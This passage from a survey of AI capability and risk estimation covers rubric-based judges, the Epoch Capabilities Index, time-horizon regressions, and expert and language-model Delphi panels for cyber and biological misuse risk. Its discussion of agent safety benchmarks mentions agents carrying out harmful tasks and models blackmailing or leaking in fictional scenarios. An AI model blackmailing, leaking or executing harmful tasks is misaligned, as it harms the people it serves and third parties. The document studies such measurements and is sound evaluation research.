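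Across five methods, between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria in the model-written rubrics matched no human criterion, and the rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria. In one case, a user asked for code to convert every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric required the answer to state that this is impossible. The model's rubric required particular programming tools instead, and so favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover every query. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini went from 48.0 per cent with four sampled rubrics to 46.8 per cent with thirty-two. Results improved when human criteria were added, with Gemini-3-Flash rising from 75.4 per cent with two to 85.3 per cent with eight.

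Even with human rubrics, the judges' accuracy levelled off near 85 per cent, and some of the remaining errors came from how they combined the criteria. In one case a judge noted that both answers failed a mandatory requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five items on the list. In another it found that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but preferred it anyway for its better explanation. Both times the judge treated a mandatory requirement as one more point towards a total. Evaluators can guard against this by having the judge give a verdict on each criterion and combining the verdicts with a fixed formula, as MA-Bench does, provided that the formula doesn't let other criteria make up for a missed requirement.

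## Statistical estimates from benchmark scores

A fixed formula can also estimate capability from benchmark scores alone, without a rater. But evaluators run different models on different benchmarks, so their scores can't always be compared directly. An old model may have a score only in school arithmetic and a new model only in research mathematics, and 80 per cent on the arithmetic is a much smaller achievement than 20 per cent on the research problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) handles this by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI uses this method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single capability score.

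### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The method adapts item response theory, a set of statistical techniques from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

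Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, an ECI of 141.96. The model scored 78 per cent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. Inverting the logistic function gives ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 for OTIS Mock AIME and ln(0.19/0.81) = −1.45 for FrontierMath. If both slopes are 0.1 per ECI point, a value chosen for illustration, the model is 12.7 points above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME and 14.5 points below that of FrontierMath, so their difficulties are 129.3 and 156.5. The formula then predicts that a model with an ECI of 150 would score σ(2.07), or 89 per cent, on OTIS Mock AIME and σ(−0.65), or 34 per cent, on FrontierMath.

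Real scores rarely all imply the same capability. If a new model scored 90 per cent on the competition and 30 per cent on FrontierMath, the first score would imply a capability of 151.3 and the second 148.0. A least-squares fit minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, which here gives a capability a little under 149. This is closer to the FrontierMath figure because a one-point change in capability changes the predicted score more at 30 per cent than at 90.

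The difficulties and slopes are also unknown beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so the scale depends on models tested on several benchmarks to link the benchmarks together. The researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 141.96 therefore means nothing by itself, but a gap of ten points should mean the same anywhere on the scale if the statistical model is right.

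The index has changed since the paper and now combines item response theory with Bayesian modelling, which gives an uncertainty range for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index still depends on which benchmarks are included. Item response theory normally uses the result on every question, but Ho and colleagues had only average scores for many benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, without changing any questions or answers.

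### From the index to an unmeasured quantity

Once every model has a score on one scale, evaluators can estimate a quantity that they have measured for only some of the models. The best-studied case is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR, the research organisation that measures it, runs models through software and research tasks, and a new model often has benchmark scores well before it has a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon H, which comes out in minutes:

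ln(H) = 3.69 C − 4.58.

GPT-5 has a capability C of 2.65 on the paper's original scale, so ln(H) is 5.20 and the time horizon H is about 181 minutes. Because of the logarithm, an error of 0.1 in C changes the estimate of H by about 45 per cent. On the ECI scale, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is 133.0 to 138.0. The uncertainty in the index therefore covers about a factor of two in that model's time horizon, before any error in the line.

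An evaluator could do the same for a dangerous capability, such as the share of practice networks that a model can break into. The evaluator would test some models directly, fit a line from the index to their results, and use the line to estimate results for the rest.

The usual measure of how well such a line works is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

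An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On new data, R² can be negative if the line does worse than the average. A line tends to fit the points used to determine it better than new ones, so Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to a random 60 per cent of the models and calculated an R² of 0.85 on the other 40 per cent. The paper implies a total of about 26 models, so the check used only about ten.

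Even with an R² of 0.85, an estimated time horizon is typically off by nearly a factor of two. Across 19 models with published time horizons, the natural logarithm of the horizon has a standard deviation of about 1.7. The 15 per cent of variance left unexplained therefore gives a typical error of 0.66 in the logarithm.

Single benchmarks mostly did worse than the combined index. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Two of the 18, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, had negative values. FrontierMath reached 0.97 with only about ten models, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the small sample may explain the high value.

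### The line and the next model

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before METR had published a result for it. Donahue used developers' self-reported scores, on a different scale from Epoch AI's. A line fitted to 14 models from September 2024 onwards had an R² of 0.977 and gave an estimate of 16.4 hours for the new model's time horizon.

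There are two ways to put an interval around that figure. A confidence interval for the line covers uncertainty about where the line runs, since 14 other models would have produced a slightly different one. But an individual model won't sit exactly on the line, even if the line is right. A prediction interval includes that scatter as well. For a straight-line fit, the standard errors are

for the line: s √(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S)

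for a new model: s √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/S),

where s is the typical scatter of the models around the line, n is the number of models, x₀ is the new model's score, x̄ is the average score and S is the sum of squared distances from that average. The extra 1 is the new model's own scatter. Collecting more models shrinks the other terms towards zero and leaves the 1 where it is.

Donahue published the data, so the difference can be calculated. The scatter s is 0.172, the average score is 154.3, S is about 3,772, and Mythos Preview has a score of 186.6. The square roots are 0.59 and 1.16. The 90 per cent interval is 13.7 to 19.7 hours for the line and 11.5 to 23.4 hours for a new model. Donahue's chart shows a band for the line, which comes from refitting it to resampled sets of models. Someone deciding what safeguards a particular model needs should use the wider interval.

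Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the formulas treat every score and time horizon as exact. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the 14 models, with an interval from 5.3 to about 66 hours.

### Near-perfect fits that disagree

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, partly from internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant read AECI values off a published chart and regressed time horizons on them. The fit had an R² above 0.99 and gave an estimated time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and the consultant repeated the analysis in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. The estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 33.8 hours. The news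 site Aigazine also reports an earlier forecast that Epoch AI made from the ECI itself.

| Forecast | Scores behind the index | Models in the fit | R² | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | About 26, with 40 per cent held out | 0.85 (held-out models) | GPT-5: 3.0 hours |
| Epoch AI, relayed by Aigazine | ECI | Not given | 0.92 | Claude Opus 4.5: 2.6 hours |
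| Donahue, recent models | Developers' own reports | 14 | 0.977 | Mythos Preview: 16.4 hours |
| Donahue, all models | Developers' own reports | 19 | 0.946 | Mythos Preview: 15.9 hours |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | AECI, 25 evaluations | Not given in the text | Above 0.99 | Mythos Preview: 40.3 hours |
| *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* | AECI, 11 evaluations | Not given in the text | Not given in the text | Mythos Preview: 33.8 hours |

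Donahue's line and the first AECI line both fit their data almost perfectly, but their estimates for the same model differ by a factor of about 2.5, so at least one must be badly wrong. METR could not settle which, because it later established only that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon above 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

I think the main reason to distrust these values of R² is that newer models are better at nearly everything.

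Any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated. Donahue's table includes release dates, so we can check how much this matters. For the same 14 models, a straight line fitted using only release dates, without benchmark scores, has an R² of 0.94 and predicts about 11 hours for Mythos Preview.

The index is still a better predictor than release date, and it accounts for about 63 per cent of the variation that release date leaves unexplained. But the 14 models come from three developers, and many are successive versions of the same product, so they amount to fewer than 14 independent observations. Comparing models of the same age is a harder test. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were released on the same day and scored 173.8 and 177.0. Donahue's line implies that Opus 4.6 should have a time horizon about 1.2 times as long as that of GPT-5.3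 Codex, but METR measured it at about twice as long (12.0 hours against 5.8).

### Whether one general factor covers specific dangers

All these forecasts are of time horizons on mostly software tasks. Using the index to estimate how much a model could help with a pathogen or a network intrusion also requires assuming that the specific danger rises with general capability.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested a similar assumption for economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multistep tool use. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, and the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79.

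Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks share, and it was correlated with release date (R² of about 0.5). To separate general ability from the passage of time, Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The largest factor's share fell to 59.6 per cent. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models tend to be more capable. But the correlation of 0.79 was calculated before the adjustment, so some of it may only reflect older models being worse at everything.

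The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. Zhu also withheld each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 per cent. This small improvement held under the linear methods that fitted best but reversed under methods based on decision trees.

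For economic work, then, a general index gives an evaluator most of what they need to estimate a model's performance. It is less clear whether this holds for dangerous capabilities, which none of Zhu's twelve benchmarks test. Developers want every new model to be better at office tasks, which would keep those scores moving together, but a developer may filter hazardous biology out of one model's training data and leave it in another's.

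Models from different developers already differ in ordinary skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models fell short of the prediction and Gemini models exceeded it. One option is to use an index that measures skills closer to the dangerous capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional cybersecurity benchmarks, which Epoch AI built because the general index contains almost none. A narrower index draws on less broad data than the general one, but it is the more relevant predictor for the intrusion example.

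Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent sessions were unsafe, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. With seven models, skill at recognising harmless sessions on R-Judge had a rank correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

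The correlation between the same R-Judge measure and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce an R² of 0.977 on 14 models, so it doesn't explain the time-horizon fits. Chance correlations are a bigger concern for dangerous capabilities, where an evaluator might have direct results for only seven or nine models and a much looser relationship.

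The audit measures safe behaviour, so it cannot establish whether a general index tracks dangerous abilities. AgentHarm mixes behaviour with ability, because it counts a model as safe if the model attempts a harmful task and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of the 18 models but was among the weakest on graduate-level science questions, so some of its score may reflect incompetence. Wang and colleagues found that a combined knowledge score correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with refraining from blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set from 21 models to 40. An evaluator can learn little about a model's tendencies from its ECI.

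### Where the inference breaks

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly to find software flaws could score poorly on science and general reasoning, and a regression on ECI would then predict weak hacking ability. This is the most dangerous of the errors because it makes a harmful model look safe.

Benchmark contamination, by contrast, can make an estimate too high. A model's index overstates its ability if test questions have leaked into its training data or its developer has tuned it for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more of this tuning. Contamination can also make the estimate for a clean model too low. If several models in the regression have inflated scores but ordinary time horizons, the fitted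 line associates high scores with modest horizons, and a clean model with the same score gets an estimate below its real ability.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Donahue reports that an index based on developers' own scores differs by 6 to 11 points from one based on third-party tests. On Donahue's line, mixing the two sets of scores would change a forecast by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.

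Saturation makes the index imprecise for the most capable models. With the slope of 0.1 from the earlier example, a rise from 50 to 52 per cent on a benchmark corresponds to 0.8 ECI points, while a rise from 95 to 97 per cent corresponds to 5.3 points, or about one doubling of the time horizon. A few questions with wrong answer keys could account for the whole rise from 95 to 97 per cent. Harder benchmarks help only once models start to solve them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. When Anthropic published the AECI for Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that few benchmarks existed at that model's level.

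The estimates that matter most for safety usually lie outside the fitted range, because evaluators care most about models more capable than any they have tested. Mythos Preview scored almost ten points higher than any model in Donahue's data. The prediction interval widens with distance from the average, but it assumes that the line stays straight. Fitted to all 19 models, a straight line gave an estimate of 15.9 hours for Mythos Preview, a quadratic curve 27.1 and a cubic curve 7.7. The cubic had the highest R², at 0.978, but its estimate was below the 12 hours that METR had already measured for the less capable Opus 4.6.

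Trends over time can also change slope. Ho and colleagues show that a line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have underestimated progress over the following year, when developers began releasing reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI has since grown by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Results for a dangerous capability may vary too little to fit a useful regression. If every model so far has failed the network intrusion, the regression will predict that the next model will fail too, however high its benchmark index. Evaluators can instead record how many steps of the intrusion each model completed, which gives the regression some variation. They then have to decide how strongly completing three of the four steps predicts completing the fourth.

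## Estimates by panels of experts and of language models

When there are too few direct results to fit a line, evaluators can ask specialists for a probability. Expert elicitation follows a fixed procedure so that the answer depends less on who speaks first or loudest. In a Delphi process, panel members separately write down their estimates and reasons. They then read each other's, usually without names, and revise their own.

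### Estimating one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot of a modified Delphi process. The experts considered a criminal group that had got into a large company through targeted phishing emails and now had to develop and deploy malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that, without AI, the group had a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at this step. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise that chance.

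The researchers described the model's abilities using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 "capture the flag" tasks, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. Each task lists how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five tasks, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the group was to succeed if this was the hardest task the model could solve. They told the experts to assume that the group had full access to the model's abilities, without refusals.

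The experts spent 15 minutes on each task. They used half of that time to read a description and make a first estimate, then discussed the task for five minutes and revised their estimates. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The researchers averaged the final estimates without asking for a consensus.

The researchers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Two of those could not attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misread the question. That left estimates from seven people for the first two tasks and from five for the other three. The experts worked in two separate groups, whose average final estimates were as follows.

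| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The models of the time reliably solved tasks of up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues conclude that these models raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40 and 65 per cent.

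The experts' estimates for the hardest task averaged 58 per cent, but no expert gave that figure. The three experts in Group A said 70, 70 and 75 per cent, and the two in Group B both said 38. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that a puzzle is one isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. The gap between the groups grew from about 1 percentage point on the easiest task to 34 on the hardest, so the groups did not differ by a constant amount across tasks.

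Discussion brought the estimates closer together within each group but not between the groups. On the fourth task, Group A's first estimates ranged from 40 to 60 per cent and its final ones from 55 to 60. Group B's two estimates moved from 32 and 35 per cent to 33 and 33. If the researchers had run only one of the groups, they would have seen a panel converging on an answer and missed the disagreement between groups.

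Some of the problems came from how the question was posed. Experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task reliably or had done so only once. They also pointed out that a task can take a long time just because it is tedious. Two members of Group A gave a lower estimate for the third task than for the second, although a model that can solve harder tasks should be at least as useful. Others felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

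Better wording and more time could fix those problems but would not show whether skill at puzzles carries over to real attacks. Murray and colleagues say more puzzles won't help with that, and they recommend tests closer to the real work, such as uplift studies.

### From one step to a whole attack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from malware development to the other parts of an attack. Like the pilot, the method comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Modellers first choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. They split its risk into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. They estimate each factor for a world without AI, mostly from incident data.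 Then they choose benchmarks relevant to the factors, and a panel estimates how each factor would change as a model solves harder benchmark tasks. Finally, a simulation combines the estimates to give the total risk.

A Bayesian network holds the pieces together. This is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it, with a probability distribution for every quantity given the ones that point to it. Here the benchmark result B comes first, and arrows lead from it to each step of the attack. For an attack with three necessary steps,

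P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | B) × P(step 2 | step 1, B) × P(step 3 | step 2, B).

The vertical bar means "given", so the experts estimate the chance of each step for an attacker who has already completed the one before.

Suppose an attacker has to get into a network, move through it and take data out. There are two independent ways in, which work 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and the attacker can try both. The chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. If each of the other two steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack works in 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 11 per cent of attempts. If AI adds ten percentage points to each of the four probabilities, the chance of getting in rises to 58 per cent, and the whole attack works in 0.58 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21 per cent of attempts, almost double the original rate.

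The other factors multiply this again. If 20 groups each try 10 times a year and each success causes $2 million of damage, the expected damage without AI is $44 million a year. If AI also raises the number of groups to 24 and the attempts per group to 12, the expected damage rises to about $120 million a year.

For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer fits distributions to these answers, draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Each repetition uses one expert's answers for every factor, so an expert's pessimism about attackers stays combined with the same expert's pessimism about damage.

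Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. Compared with no AI, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised expected damage in seven scenarios and lowered it in two, a ransomware attack on large companies and the espionage scenario. The researchers warn against using the exact figures for decisions, and the two decreases support that warning.

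Part of the explanation was a belief that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other part was the width of the ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

If a baseline has a best guess of 10 attackers and limits of 5 and 100, its average is 24. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of 12 and limits of 8 and 20, its average is just under 13. The average falls by almost half even though the best guess rises by a fifth, only because the second range is narrower. Something like this happened in the two scenarios, where language models replaced the experts and often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's.

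### Replacing the experts with language models

The method needs more estimates than people can easily supply. One scenario, ransomware against a small company, had ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so each expert had to give up to 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then complete a second round. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this scenario, and nine agreed. For all nine scenarios, the team used five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each instructed to answer as a different specialist. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

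Human experts and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. The results section does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the human estimate. If the human estimate were 40 per cent, a difference of 15 percentage points would put the simulated estimate at 25 or 55 per cent, while a relative difference of 15 per cent would put it at 34 or 46 per cent. The second reading fits the wording slightly better, but the paper is not clear enough to cite for either.

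The two panels disagreed, however, on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The factors are multiplied together, so halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack divides the total by eight. In some cases the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

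The simulated experts also varied less among themselves. This could reflect real agreement, or it could be because all five personas ran on one model. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) later compared the effects of persona and model on the same scenario. In the first round, different personas on one model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, and the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panels had seen a summary of their first answers, the personas differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. Changing the model is therefore a better way to get a second opinion from a simulated panel than changing the personas.

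The simulated estimates also did not always rise with task difficulty. Some were lower for a hard benchmark task than for an easier one, although the instructions said that the hypothetical AI could do every task up to the one described. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have reacted to how relevant a task looked, or may have judged difficulty more accurately than the official ranking. The human experts may have been more consistent partly because they saw all the tasks at once and could compare their estimates. In the pilot, which presented tasks one at a time, two of the humans made the same mistake.

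The human panel was also an imperfect standard. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task under one factor. Experts varied in how much they widened their ranges when they were far from the group's average, with correlations between width and distance running from 0.08 to 0.8.

### Evidence or recall

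Agreement with people shows little about accuracy when the people disagree among themselves, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. The cybersecurity benchmarks BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym each have published success rates for 10 to 23 AI agents. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the other results and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden result.

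With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 points for guessing the average of the visible results. Two of the study's three open-weight models did about as well, but the third, Llama-4 Maverick, had a correlation of only 0.74 on Cybench.

The researchers then withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks and left only the numbers. In the following comparison, the BountyBench figures are correlations within one type of task. They are lower than the headline figure because a panel gets a high overall correlation just by knowing that agents repair flaws far more often than they detect them.

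| Benchmark | Correlation with names and descriptions | Correlation with both withheld |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Cybench | 0.97 | −0.22 |
| CyberGym | 0.92 | −0.40 |

Uninformed guessing produces negative values like these in this test. When the hidden result is high, the average of the remaining results is slightly lower, and vice versa. Someone who always guessed the average of the visible results would get a correlation of exactly −1.

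Lorenz and Fritz take the drop as evidence that the panels use the information they receive. They also checked in two ways whether the names merely let the models recall memorised scores. When they asked the models for an agent's Cybench score with no other information, the errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 in the full procedure. When they kept only agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended, the errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The other two benchmarks appeared only after the training data ended.

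So memorised scores are not the main explanation, but the panels seem to be doing something between reciting an answer and reasoning from evidence about an attack. Nearly all the improvement came from identifying the agents, while describing the benchmark made hardly any difference. In one example, a panellist ranked GPT-4o below the newer Claude models and above o3-mini, then picked a number between theirs. This relies on background knowledge of which models are stronger, which a human expert would use too. Some of the descriptions also helped. The one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Cybench includes its success on tasks that expert humans solve within 11 minutes, which nearly gives away part of the result.

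This skill is useful for filling gaps in a table of benchmark scores, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. These tests cannot show whether it carries over to the question in the pilot, where the experts had to reason from a puzzle to a real attack. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on known results and sensitivity to evidence as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable estimator. They also report that the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. On CyberGym, the largest error came with the highest predictions, where the hidden agent was better than any the panel could see. Regressions on benchmark scores have the same weakness when a new model outperforms all earlier ones.

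Panels simulated by language models also answered the pilot's questions. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 percentage points of Group A's on average, while Groups A and B were 16.6 points apart. Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from Group A's, and mostly higher. GPT-5.1 may be close to Group A only because its estimates rest on the same assumption, that puzzle skill transfers, so the agreement isn't necessarily evidence that Group A is right.

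The strongest argument for simulated panels is their low cost. The pilot rerun with GPT-5.1 cost $1.69 and took five minutes, so researchers can reword a question and try again. This helped them fix an unclear question in the ransomware scenario. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 for victims who pay and stated that 30 per cent pay. The human experts started from $550,000, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After the researchers clarified the question, every simulated expert started within 6 per cent of $550,000.

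The Delphi procedure made this error worse in one of the panels. The only Opus 4.1 panellist that had read the question correctly first estimated $575,000, then lowered its estimate to $275,000 after seeing that the others were far lower. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panellist kept its estimate and explained the likely misunderstanding. Feedback pulls members towards the majority whether or not the majority is right, so the first-round answers are worth keeping.

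Estimates can still differ widely after the question is clarified. In the ransomware scenario, with a baseline of 10 attackers, the median estimates for the most capable AI were 30 from the humans, 27 from GPT-5.1 and 175 from Opus 4.1. The written reasons did not explain the gap, since both models listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

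There are fewer incidents in biology than in cybercrime, so estimates rely more on judgement. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events to convert test results into risk. In its main example, a hypothetical study finds that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a second hypothetical study, on the operational side of an attack, also gives significant results. Given these findings, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

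The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. The death figure is an average over many years with no deaths and a rare catastrophe. Dividing it by the probability implies about two million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends as heavily on the assumed size of the epidemic as on how much AI helps undergraduates.

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. According to GovAI, their medians were similar to the author's, and all the forecasts were highly uncertain. The similarity is some evidence that the author's estimates are not outliers, but it is weaker evidence than eleven independent forecasts would be, because the reviewers were responding to the author's report.

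### Asking about the outcome directly

All of these models ultimately rely on expert judgement, so an alternative is to have experts estimate the outcome directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how particular AI capabilities would change it. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, another summary of the study, the experts' estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain capabilities. It fell back close to the starting level when they assumed safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

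The survey's fivefold increase is close to GovAI's sixfold one. This agreement is mild support at best, because GovAI counts only attacks by lone terrorists, while the survey covers any large human-caused epidemic.

There is a good case for asking for the overall estimate directly, because when separate estimates are multiplied, their errors multiply too. If five factors are each typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors all run in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 7.6. A direct estimate has only one error, although it may be large. Splitting an attack into steps can also leave out a route that nobody thought of, whereas a person asked about epidemics in general can allow for surprises. A long calculation also looks more precise than the guesses that went into it.

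The modellers defend their approach mainly by pointing to its uses. Murray and colleagues argue that a risk model with separate steps shows which step is holding attackers back, where new tests would reduce the most uncertainty, and how two abilities that seem harmless alone might be dangerous together. Critics can also dispute specific steps. In the pilot, the steps made it possible to trace the disagreement to a single question, whether skill at puzzles transfers. Measurements can later replace guesses one at a time, and the mapping from benchmark results to risk can be reused for new AI models. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses do not change, its makers know it needs fixing.

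These are good reasons to build such models, but they don't show that the totals are more accurate than a direct guess. Evaluators could use both methods by asking experts to estimate the outcome before anyone has seen the steps, then comparing that estimate with the product of the step estimates. If the direct estimate is ten times higher, either the model omits an important route or the experts have not thought through how hard each step is, and it would be useful to know which.

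### Problems that remain

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at SaferAI, report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, openly discusses the weaknesses of the approach, including the participants' doubts that the available data justify very detailed models.

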